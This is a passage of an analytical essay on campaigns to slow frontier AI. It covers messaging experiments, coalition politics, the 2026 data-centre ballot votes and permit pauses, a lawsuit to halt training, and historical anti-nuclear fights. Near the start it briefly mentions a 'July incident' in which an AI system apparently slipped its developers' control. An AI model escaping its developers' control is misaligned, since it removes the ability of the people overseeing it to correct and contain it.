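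A trigger event also influences what people ask for. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, made sexualised fake images of real people, including children. The images caused outrage in many countries and quick responses, all of which the Contentious Politics of AI Network logged. Indonesia banned Grok for a time, the British government said it would bring chatbots under its online safety law, and Grok restricted image-making to paying subscribers. None of these measures slowed the training of the next model. Mass layoffs would probably lead to demands for income support, and a weapons disaster to demands for limits on weapons. Demands for a halt to frontier AI are most likely to follow if an AI system escapes its developers' control and does serious damage in public. The July incident was a mild version of this, and it became widely known only alongside the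 September warnings.

### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to lead with the risk of human extinction. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a pre-registered randomised experiment with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation.

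The petition makes the study stronger evidence than an opinion poll, although signing takes only a moment. The scores rank the harms against one another and are not percentages of people. The study covered only Britain, and Americans might respond differently. Social Change Lab had proposed experiments in both Britain and the United States in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding appeal on Manifund.

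Social Change Lab research seen by Transformer found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat, and the Contentious Politics of AI Network concluded that weapons were therefore the most likely cause of protest. In the experiment, however, the environment ranked first for willingness to act. One plausible reason is that residents can object to a data centre at the next council meeting, while few people know what to do about autonomous weapons.

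Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had already argued for leading with concrete harms. They described three obstacles to the extinction message: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in their own lives to connect the danger to. In their test on 1,063 people, messages about risks to jobs and to children did best. Jobs did much less well in the British experiment, so the two studies agree more about which messages fail than about which work. Trippenbach and colleagues expect public anger about everyday harms to make politicians care about AI in general, which would make it easier to regulate the most dangerous systems.

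In the March experiment, extinction did less than any other harm to move people to act. PauseAI's best reply comes from September, when people from the AI companies were warning of extinction on the news and Miller said that "suddenly the message clicks". Both can be true, because the experiment measured the average reader, whereas PauseAI grew by finding an unusually worried minority. Its 20,000 people are only about 0.03% of the British population. Warnings about extinction don't seem to push other worries aside either. In experiments on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

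PauseAI has another reason to keep the message, because the danger of losing control is the main argument for stopping training at all. Somebody who joins over water use may leave once a developer promises a better cooling system. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. That lets it recruit on whatever issue works locally without changing its demand. It still has to persuade people who came about water to march for a worldwide pause, which neither experiment tested.

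### Whether the coalition wants the same thing

Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, has argued against building a mass movement on AI safety because he expects crude slogans and unworkable proposals to take it over. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that safety campaigners and other opponents of AI disagree about the facts on some subjects, such as the water use of data centres. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks that such critics underestimate the public. She also says that the climate movement's factions disagree about almost everything except the goal of slowing and reversing global warming, and she wonders whether opponents of AI could ever agree on a goal like that.

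For now their goals differ. Trade unions mostly want a say over AI at work, which companies can grant while continuing to train AI models. In early 2026, 15,000 nurses went on strike in New York with AI among the issues, and won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time. In Britain, 99% of voting members of the actors' union Equity backed refusing digital scans on set.

Parents mostly want safer products. In polling for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI, and 74% wanted safety tests on chatbots before release. Testing could delay a product, but it needn't affect how capable the next model is.

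Rural residents usually want to stop one data centre. Thirty-five people came to the December march by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks plans a large data centre near Great Torrington. Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor, told Socialist Worker that she feared for the water supply after a severe drought. XLinks says its cooling system would not drain local supplies. Of all these demands, the residents' demand bears most directly on frontier AI, because training needs data centres, but the developer could satisfy it by building elsewhere.

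These groups can still help one another. Unions have members and money, and residents have the local knowledge to fight a planning application, all of which PauseAI lacks. But a government that wanted to protect frontier AI could win over each group separately with concessions, and it would have good reason to try.

Party politics could divide them too. In the United States, opposition to AI has so far cut across the parties. The Republican governor of Florida, Ron DeSantis, has taken a strong line against AI, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley has worked with a Democrat to keep data centres from raising household electricity bills. De Simone wants to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, concluded from a survey experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany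 and Italy that politicising AI makes people harder to mobilise. Irreplaceable's partners lean heavily to the left, so its help may make it harder for PauseAI to reach conservatives, including many of the rural residents who are fighting data centres.

Nurses, parents, farmers and people afraid of extinction can all support the slogan "Freeze AI Now" because it doesn't specify whether the freeze would apply to new data centres, new products or the training of new models. The nuclear freeze campaign made a more exact demand, that both superpowers halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. A government offer to freeze only one of the three would test how much Irreplaceable's partners agree on.

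## Blocking sites, permits and construction

The Devon residents who marched in December can contest the permission that the company they oppose needs to build, which is a well-tested method. Many bodies can usually block a large project, including planning boards, environmental regulators, grid operators and sometimes courts. Opponents of nuclear power took their case to such bodies for two decades. They seldom won an outright refusal, but they often helped delay a reactor so long that its owner ran short of money.

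### How delay becomes cost

A company building a power station spends money for years before it sells any electricity, and it pays interest all the while. Suppose it spends a total of *C* in *T* equal instalments, one at the end of each year, at an interest rate *r*. Interest runs on the first instalment for *T* − 1 years, on the next for *T* − 2, and on the last for none. Added together, the instalments and the interest come to

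*C* × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1) / (*r* × *T*)

For a $10 billion project at 10% interest, the bill at opening depends heavily on the timetable.

| Timetable | Bill at opening |
|---|---|
| Six years of construction | $12.9 billion |
| Twelve years of construction | $17.8 billion |
| Six years of construction, then six years waiting for a licence | $22.8 billion |

A delay is most expensive near the end of construction, when the company is paying interest on everything it has spent. But the owner of a nearly finished plant has good reason to complete it, because the money already spent can't be recovered and only the remaining cost has to be weighed against future sales. A delay before construction adds little interest, but the owner has invested little and can still walk away. Early opposition is therefore more likely to get a plant cancelled, while late opposition is more likely to add enormously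 to its cost.

The formula covers interest alone. Long delays also bring higher wages and prices, redesigns when safety rules change, and years of lost sales.

### Three reactors

In 1973 a regional utility picked Wyhl, a wine-growing village on the German bank of the Rhine, for a nuclear power station. Farmers feared that vapour from the cooling towers would shade their vines. In January 1975, 55% of the village's voters agreed to sell the utility the land. Much of the opposition came from neighbouring villages, from Alsace across the river and from the university town of Freiburg. Protesters occupied the site the day after construction began in February. Police with water cannon removed them two days later, and that weekend about 28,000 people came and retook the site. The occupation lasted roughly eight months.

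The dispute then moved to the courts. Judges in Freiburg ruled against the building permit in 1977 because the design had no outer shield in case the reactor vessel burst, but a higher court overruled them in 1982. By then, electricity demand had fallen well short of the forecasts. In 1983 the state premier, Lothar Späth, announced that the region could do without the plant for another ten years, and the utility never built it. The occupation and the lawsuits had delayed construction until the economic case weakened. Without them, the utility would probably have finished the reactor in the early 1980s and run it for decades, even with the lower demand.

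The cancellation applied only to Wyhl. The French plant at Fessenheim, about 30 km up the Rhine, started up in 1977, and another reactor opened at Neckarwestheim, in the same German state as Wyhl, in 1989.

At Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, American campaigners copied the Wyhl occupation. In May 1977 police arrested 1,414 of them, and the state held many in armouries for up to two weeks, but construction continued. A dispute over electricity bills did the plant's owner more damage. Public Service Company of New Hampshire had begun charging its customers for the unfinished plant, and in 1978 Hugh Gallen won the governorship largely by attacking the charge. A 1979 law banned it, so the company had to pay the interest itself until the plant opened, at a time when interest rates were very high.

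After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, federal regulators required evacuation plans for everyone within about ten miles of a reactor, which gave states a new way to block a plant. Part of Massachusetts lay inside Seabrook's zone, and after Chernobyl the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to submit a plan. The company finished one reactor in 1986 but couldn't run it. At 10% interest, a delay of three and a half years adds about $2 billion to the $5 billion already spent. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. That November President Reagan let federal officials draw up plans where states refused, and Seabrook began selling power in 1990. In 1972 the company had expected to pay under $1 billion for two reactors. It and its partners ended up with one, which cost more than $6 billion and still runs.

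Shoreham, on Long Island, came up against the same rule. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in the mid-1960s and expected it to cost about $75 million. Some 15,000 people demonstrated there in June 1979, but it was county officials who kept the plant shut. In February 1983 Suffolk County's legislature voted 15 to 1 that the area could not be evacuated safely, and Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. The company finished the plant anyway and tested it at low power. In 1989 it agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1 in return for higher electricity prices. Federal regulators granted a full licence that spring, after the company had agreed to the sale. Shoreham cost about $6 billion and never ran commercially, and Long Island's electricity customers paid much of the bill.

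Seabrook opened and Shoreham didn't, although the two nuclear plants had similar costs and each lacked an evacuation plan that a state governor had refused to supply. This was probably because only Shoreham's opponent could offer the owner a deal. New York State regulated the prices charged by Shoreham's owner, so Governor Cuomo could offer terms for closing the plant that kept the company solvent. New Hampshire's governor in the late 1980s wanted Seabrook open, and the governor who opposed it, in neighbouring Massachusetts, had nothing to offer its owners.

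American utilities cancelled about a hundred reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because demand slowed, borrowing was expensive and regulators kept changing the rules. Many of those reactors were in places with no significant protest. Protest had more influence where opponents could challenge permits. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies and attributed much of the difference in outcomes to political institutions. French opponents could be as determined as German and American ones, but the French state gave them few ways to challenge reactors in court or during licensing, and France built more than fifty.

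### Missiles in the suburbs

Local residents have opposed weapons sites as well as power stations. In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a network of nuclear-tipped interceptor missiles intended to protect American cities against a small Chinese attack. The army chose sites close to the cities, including suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle. People who had shown little interest in missile defence objected to having nuclear warheads near their homes. Physicists from the Argonne laboratory near Chicago told residents that an accidental explosion was unlikely but possible. In January 1969 about a thousand people came to a meeting in Reading, outside Boston, to challenge army officers, and members of Congress began to question the programme.

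On 6 February Melvin Laird, the new defence secretary, stopped work on the sites. Five weeks later President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment to protect missile silos in thinly populated areas. Many of the residents had wanted the sites moved, but the argument continued, and in August the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two missile defence sites each, and later to one. The army completed a single site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months.

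The protests probably had a large effect on where the missiles went and a small one on the treaty, which the Soviet Union also wanted. Sentinel was also vulnerable because many scientists thought cheap decoys would defeat it and Nixon had no attachment to his predecessor's plan.

Sentinel is the most encouraging of these cases for anyone who hopes that complaints about a site can grow into doubts about a technology. But its short-range interceptors had to be near the cities they defended, so when the suburbs refused them, the system could no longer serve its original purpose. AI lacks this weakness because a company can train a model anywhere with enough power and a good data link.

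### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 of the results favoured limits, according to a count by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted development or expressed opposition to it, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13 results that favoured limits, voters seem to have rejected measures that would have helped a developer. The one result that didn't favour limits was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments, including data centres.

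Other counts differ slightly. Bloomberg Economics counted 46 measures passed or on track to pass, according to *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at thirteen, while Ballotpedia and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) both put it at ten. Mahoney also writes that every successful measure either banned construction or halted all planned facilities in town, which overstates their effect, since Ballotpedia counted only five full bans.

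Ohio held 21 of the votes. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed charter changes against very large data centres in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. In Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). The recall doesn't cancel the project, but it may discourage officials elsewhere from supporting similar ones.

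The result of 40 out of 41 overstates how hostile the country is, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people start in towns where they are already angry. But surveys of people who had no such measure on their ballot also found widespread opposition. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The second figure is harder to interpret because the question combined two subjects and voters could call several issues major factors.

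Governors matter more than towns because they control permits for a whole state. Stock and Thornton reported that candidates who had promised to stop or pause construction won in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas, and that the winners in New York and Oregon had pledged to prolong existing pauses. Ruddock adds Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree. About 40% of pending American capacity is in states where an incoming governor has made such a promise, according to Cleanview, a market intelligence company. Goldman Sachs put the share at about 45%, counting the states it thought likely to restrict data centres. Both figures cover planned capacity in those states, much of which may already have permits.

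### Pauses that ended early, and projects that ended

The pause in Texas, the country's largest data centre market, shows how little a temporary order can achieve. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who signed a 20-year tax break for data centres in 2015, turned against them in the summer of 2026 as rural counties opposed them. In August he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, he told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits to data centre projects until the reviews were finished.

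The order didn't work well even while it was in force. Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* that two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, had identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. Some construction permits had cleared through an automated filing system. The regulator then suspended 17 approvals and switched to paper applications.

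Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the pause straight after the vote. He lifted it ten days after the vote, when it had lasted eight weeks. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that the regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, before the grid operator had published its audit findings. One of the first permits went to a gas-fired power plant for SpaceX's planned $24 billion data centre in the Rio Grande Valley. Acemoglu and Robinson described the same problem with rulers who make concessions under threat and can withdraw them once the threat passes, though here the threat was an election.

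Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027, which leaves developers about nine weeks to collect permits. She has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes lasting protections. Its regular session ends on 31 May, and bills passed during it would generally take effect in September. Since winning, she has been reassuring business. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN, but she said she objected to the way they took advantage of Texas.

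New York acted before Texas and has kept its restrictions. In July Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium, which covers projects needing more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). It lasts up to a year. State legislators have since passed a stricter bill, which was on its way to Hochul at the start of December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026). In October Oregon extended its own freeze to cover air and water permits until July 2027.

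Several developers have abandoned planned sites. Energy Storage Solutions dropped a $19.2 billion campus in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, in the summer, after residents objected and the county discussed a two-year moratorium, according to TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026), which also mentions worried investors. Huff's *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* (2026) reports that Diode Ventures cancelled a project in Henderson County, Texas, in July and blamed Abbott's harder line on rural sites. Three weeks after the election, Vantage Data Centers gave up its Trident site in Aurora, Colorado, under pressure over energy use and secrecy, according to The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026), a local report with little detail.

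These developers withdrew early, before they had spent much on their sites, as the cost of delay would suggest. But Vantage's withdrawal in Colorado does not affect its Stargate Frontier campus in Shackelford County, Texas, a 1,820-megawatt site already under construction as part of OpenAI's Stargate programme.

Developers can also fight back in court. Hill County, apparently the first Texas county to pass a data center moratorium, rescinded it in June after a lawsuit and replaced it with a checklist of requirements (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

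### Whether this reaches frontier training

Town-level bans have barely affected total data-centre construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, checked the projects individually. By October, more than 300 local moratoriums covered areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor). Only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to face delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The rest already had their approvals, were outside the banned area, or would not need the missing permit until the ban had expired. The estimate leaves out the Texas pause and any sites that developers never proposed because of local hostility, and SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to the industry. Even so, these limitations can't fully explain the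 gap between 300 bans and three delays.

Statewide restrictions are harder to avoid, but their effect depends on timing. Just before the election, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimated that roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the top 20 states was already under construction. Capacity due in 2028 is more exposed because most of it has not been started. They expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, with Texas accounting for close to 30%. States where a candidate for governor wanted a pause account for roughly 30 gigawatts of the 2028 total.

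If all of those candidates had won and all of those gigawatts had then been delayed, the country would still add about 32 gigawatts in 2028, on top of the roughly 38 due in 2027. Neither happened, so this is the extreme case. Even then, the stock of computers would keep growing at close to the 2027 pace, instead of speeding up as the industry had planned.

How much this would slow frontier AI depends on how companies use the computers they already have. Data centres both train new models and run finished ones for customers. A developer short of capacity can turn customers away, raise prices or serve a cheaper model, and keep its largest clusters for training. Doing so would reduce the revenue it needs to pay for the next clusters. But a pause on new buildings would leave installed chips running, and better training methods can get more out of them. Under a severe shortage of computing capacity,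 the next generation of models would probably arrive later and have fewer users. A movement that wanted to stop training would have to shut down computers that are already running, which none of the November measures attempted.

Developers can also go to a state without restrictions, expand a campus that already has permits, or build abroad. Each option has drawbacks, since the best sites combine cheap power with a grid connection, and several of the states that had them are now hostile to data centers. Rural counties might once have taken the projects, as the northern plains took the missile sites in the Sentinel case, but much of the opposition began in those counties.

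A data centre is also much less exposed than a reactor to the kind of delay that bankrupted Seabrook's owner, because developers can build one in two or three years. By the formula above, $10 billion spent over two years at 10% comes to $10.5 billion, and another year's wait after completion adds about $1 billion. Other losses would be larger, since chips lose value as newer ones appear and a company that falls a year behind its rivals may lose customers for good. Those losses give opponents some leverage, but they also give developers a strong reason to pay for a quick settlement.

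Developers can pay for most of what opponents want. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, lists energy bills, the environment and health among their concerns, along with anger at the power of technology companies. Hinojosa wants union labour on building projects, an end to secrecy agreements and subsidies, a say for communities, and proof that households won't pay more for power or water. A developer could meet all of Hinojosa's demands and still use the building to train any model it chose. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about candidates who ask for such conditions than about those who want a pause, since a company can pay for a grid upgrade or change a cooling system and then carry on. Some companies have begun to offer credits on household electricity bills.

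New Hampshire's experience in 1978 partly answers the question of whether opponents' motives matter. Voters there objected to a surcharge on their electricity bills rather than to nuclear power itself, yet the law that followed did more to ruin the owner of the Seabrook nuclear plant than the occupation of the site had. Motives matter less than effects until somebody offers a settlement, which people who object only to their bills may accept. A large AI company can probably afford a settlement that a small New Hampshire utility could not.

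Greg Casar, who chairs the Progressive Caucus in the House of Representatives, expects people to look back on the data centre revolt as the early tremor of an AI earthquake. Local opposition could grow into something larger, as it did with Sentinel, when worried residents gave scientists and senators an audience. Politicians would need to attach conditions on what runs inside the buildings, such as safety testing or limits on the size of training runs. A governor who controls a permit could try this, though the companies would surely sue. A bill in Congress would be on firmer legal ground.

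### Asking a court to stop training

On 12 November Public Citizen, which had monitored the Texas pause, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, rather than the construction of any building. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, and their evidence includes warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

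If the plaintiffs won, the order would apply to the companies rather than to a piece of land. Unlike with a siting ban, the companies could not escape it by moving a project to the next county, and it would cover chips already installed. It would not apply to developers the plaintiffs have not sued, including the Chinese ones.

Winning looks difficult. Since 2004 private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property. This is easier than it sounds, because in 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an association could count the staff time it had spent responding to the practice it was suing over. Persuading a judge that training a model is an unfair business practice will be harder. California courts sometimes decline such cases when a ruling would amount to setting complex economic policy, and halting the country's most valuable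 industry would clearly do that. The leaders' warnings support the claim that the danger is real, but the companies can answer that their leaders gave them openly, while asking for regulation.

Even a temporary court order to stop construction would matter, because AI develops so quickly. A court in Freiburg blocked the Wyhl nuclear reactor for five years before a higher court overruled it, and by then the state government no longer wanted the reactor. But an AI company would appeal within days, and demand for its product isn't falling.

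## Referendums, elections and parties

A court or a permit office can hold up a project, but ending a technology nationwide usually takes a law. A movement can get one by winning over the governing party, helping to replace it, or winning a referendum. Opponents of nuclear power tried all of these in the rich democracies, against governments with similar plans. They won outright in Austria and Denmark and lost almost completely in France.

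### Austria's unused reactor

In the 1960s Austria's two big parties, the Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the conservative People's Party (ÖVP), agreed to build nuclear power stations with hardly any argument. In the early 1970s more than half the people living near the first site, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, supported the plant and most of the rest were indifferent, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*. Construction began in 1972 and cost more than 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*.

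The first protesters were mostly conservatives and conservationists who saw themselves as unpolitical. About 20,000 people marched in the western province of Vorarlberg against a Swiss reactor planned just across the border, and campaigners near Linz got a second Austrian plant postponed and then dropped. Left-wing groups joined in 1975, encouraged by the site occupation at Wyhl. In autumn 1976 the government accidentally helped its opponents by starting a series of public meetings to explain nuclear power. Critics filled almost every seat, recruited new members and won national press coverage. In January 1978 a communist group discovered a plan to deliver the fuel in secret, and the operators had to fly it in by helicopter.

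Bruno Kreisky, the SPÖ chancellor, had a majority in parliament and could have started the reactor without the support of other parties. But he wanted the ÖVP to share the responsibility, and the two parties failed to agree in the first half of 1978. He therefore turned to a referendum, which he expected to win. Activists, his party's youth wing and the industrialists' federation had already suggested one, and he had previously rejected the idea.

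The vote gave the ÖVP a chance to beat Kreisky. Its chairman, Josef Taus, and most of its other leaders argued for a No, although the party officially took no side. Kreisky hinted that he might resign. "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign," he said, as translated in hdgö's *1974–1978*, a page from Austria's museum of contemporary history. This gave conservatives who had no objection to the reactor a reason to vote against it.

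On 5 November 1978, 1,606,308 Austrians, or 50.47% of voters, rejected starting the reactor. Turnout was 64%. The margin was about 30,000, so the reactor would have started if about 15,000 people had changed sides. Felix Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a comparison of 18 countries drafted in 2006, calls the result "sort of an accident" because the ÖVP's leaders very probably tipped it.

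On 15 December parliament banned nuclear power stations, including existing ones. The vote was unanimous, according to the conservation group Naturschutzbund. Kreisky stayed on, and six months later he won the biggest election victory of his career.

An ordinary parliamentary majority could have repealed the law, and supporters of the plant kept trying. In 1980 more than 420,000 people signed a petition for repeal. The owners kept 200 employees at Zwentendorf until 1985 to keep the reactor in working order. They also demanded about 7.2 billion schillings in compensation, according to court records on Jusline, a legal database. The Constitutional Court let the ban stand, partly because the loss fell entirely on public bodies. That reasoning would not help a government facing claims from an AI company's shareholders. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 ended attempts to revive the plant,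 and in 1999 Austria wrote the ban into its constitution.

Bayer studied the parliamentary debates from 1978 to 1986 and concluded that the parties did more than the movement to create Austria's anti-nuclear consensus, which formed only after Chernobyl. That seems right, but without the movement the two parties would have opened the plant without asking voters, and Austria would have had a working reactor to shut down in 1986.

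### Italy votes twice

Italians can force a vote on repealing a law if 500,000 sign a petition, and the result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, they voted on three rules that looked minor. The first let the government overrule local councils that refused a nuclear site, the second gave money to towns that hosted a plant, and the third allowed the state electricity company to take part in reactors abroad. Between 72% and 81% voted to repeal each rule, on a turnout of 65%.

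Italians did not vote directly on whether their country should have nuclear power. But the largest parties had come to support a Yes on the main question before the referendum, and governments treated the result as a vote against nuclear power. They stopped work on a half-built nuclear plant at Montalto di Castro, and by 1990 they had given up the last working reactors.

In 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's government decided to restart nuclear power in Italy and get a quarter of the country's electricity from new reactors. An opposition party had already collected the signatures for a repeal vote when the Fukushima reactors melted down in Japan in March 2011. The government suspended its plans and then rewrote the law, and Berlusconi admitted that he wanted to avoid a vote while people were frightened. The court that oversees referendums let the vote go ahead, and in June 94% of voters chose repeal.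 The result counted only if more than half of eligible voters took part, so supporters of nuclear power could have won by staying at home. Turnout was about 55%.

A repeal vote leaves a gap in the law that a later parliament can fill. Italy's first vote against nuclear power stood for 21 years before a government challenged it. The second stood for 14, until Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow nuclear power again. Both votes followed a nuclear accident in another country, and opponents could use Fukushima so quickly only because their petition was ready.

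### Germany's exit

Germany has no national referendums on policy, so opponents of nuclear power had to work through parties. In November 1976 protesters fought the police at Brokdorf, a reactor site near Hamburg. The fighting put nuclear power on the national agenda, and branches of both governing parties, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal FDP, began to turn against it. The federal government made new reactors conditional on a workable plan for their waste. According to Kolb, the authorities issued no construction licence between July 1977 and July 1982, though companies finished most of the reactors they had already begun. He also cites a 1981 estimate from the industry's own magazine that German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7 without the delays caused by court orders and changing safety rules.

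Activists founded the Green party in 1980. Germany elects its parliaments by proportional representation, so a small party that took a few per cent of the vote from the SPD and FDP could decide who governed a state. In 1983 the Greens entered the national parliament with 5.6% of the vote. After Chernobyl the SPD resolved to end nuclear power within ten years, but it was in opposition and could not act until it won the 1998 election and formed a coalition with the Greens. In June 2000 the new government agreed with the electricity companies to limit each reactor to about 32 years of operation, and a 2002 law also banned new reactors.

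Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and liberals partly reversed this in autumn 2010 by extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima disaster happened less than six months later. Within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months. About 250,000 people then marched in four cities, and the next day her party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, the state that contains Wyhl, after 58 years. A Green politician became the state's premier. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Germany kept the last three open a few months longer because it had lost Russian gas, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

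The first time conservatives governed without the SPD, they greatly weakened the agreement of 2000. Every government since 2011 has kept that year's decision, although it was expensive and many economists think it was a mistake. The most likely reason is that Merkel's own party voted for it, so for years people who wanted to keep the reactors had no major party to support. The phase-out was completed 48 years after the occupation of Wyhl.

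### The French failure

French opponents of nuclear power started earlier than the Germans, with a rally of about 15,000 people in 1971, and some of them helped to occupy the Wyhl site in Germany. Kolb rates the two movements as equally strong. Yet the French government built nearly all of its nuclear programme. Nuclear power supplied 70% of France's electricity in 1988, slightly more than the 68% planned in 1974.

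French opponents of nuclear power sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981, and courts dismissed or rejected nearly every case. West Germany's atomic law required every precaution that science and technology allowed, so judges there could examine whether a reactor was safe. France had no such law, only decrees, and opponents could challenge little except mistakes in procedure.

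Most French parties supported the nuclear programme. The Socialists had the most sympathy for the movement, but they argued more about who should own and profit from the industry than about whether it should exist. François Mitterrand's victory in 1981 was therefore the movement's last hope. He cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance was fiercest, and continued the rest of the programme almost unchanged. His government also allowed local referendums on nuclear projects, but regional authorities could overrule them. French elections mostly use local contests with two rounds of voting, so a green party with a few per cent of the vote could not threaten the other parties as the German Greens did.

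With no large party left to appeal to, the movement shrank. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) reports that by the end of the 1980s German activists dominated the few protests against French reactors near the border. The French Greens eventually got the Socialist president François Hollande to promise to cut nuclear power from about 75% of electricity to 50% by 2025, but Emmanuel Macron's government postponed the target and then dropped it. A party bargain did win a local cancellation, the closure of France's oldest plant, Fessenheim, in 2020.

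### Why the same protest won and lost

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt sorted four democracies by how easily new demands get into politics (input) and how well the state carries out its policies (output).

| | Strong at carrying out policy | Weak at carrying out policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new demands | Sweden | United States |
| Closed to new demands | France | West Germany |

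A movement works through hearings, lobbying and elections when the political system is open to it, and turns to confrontation when the system is closed. A strong state can push through whatever it decides, while a weak one tends towards stalemate. In France, where the system was closed and the state strong, opponents of nuclear power fought hard but changed little. In the United States, where the system was open and the state weak, opponents used hearings and lawsuits, and the nuclear programme stalled without any national decision to end it. West Germany's system was closed and its state weak. Opponents there combined occupations with lawsuits, the programme also stalled, and people who could not get a hearing in the old parties founded a new one. Sweden had an open system and a strong state, so this account predicts that it would have taken up the movement's demand and acted on it.

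The scheme sorts four countries into four boxes, which leaves no other case to test it against. Scholars also disagree about which box some countries belong in. Kriesi, in *The political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, counts Germany as fairly open because it has powerful states and courts, and by Kolb's figures Sweden is one of the more closed systems. Sweden also did not behave as predicted. In 1980 its voters chose among three options that all promised to end nuclear power eventually, and the country then doubled the number of working reactors to twelve. Rucht's *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990) called the whole concept too simplistic.

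Kolb tried to do better by including more countries and more explanations. He started with the rich democracies of the OECD, excluding the former communist members, and dropped eight more countries, including Australia and South Korea, because he could not find good studies of them in English. For each of the remaining 18, he estimated how many reactors the industry had intended to run before Chernobyl and what share of them the movement had prevented. He compared that share with the strength of the movement, the openness of institutions, conflict among politicians, public opinion and several other factors. The table shows some of his figures.

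| Country | Movement strength (0–8) | Conflict among politicians (0–3) | Open institutions (0–12) | Opponents minus supporters, in points | Planned reactors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5 | 3 | 1 | 24 | 100% |
| Denmark | 5 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 100% |
| Austria | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| Netherlands | 3 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 60% |
| Switzerland | 7 | 2 | 10 | −1 | 44% |
| United States | 7 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 40% |
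| West Germany | 8 | 2 | 8 | −4 | 34% |
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 7 | −4 | 25% |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 8% |
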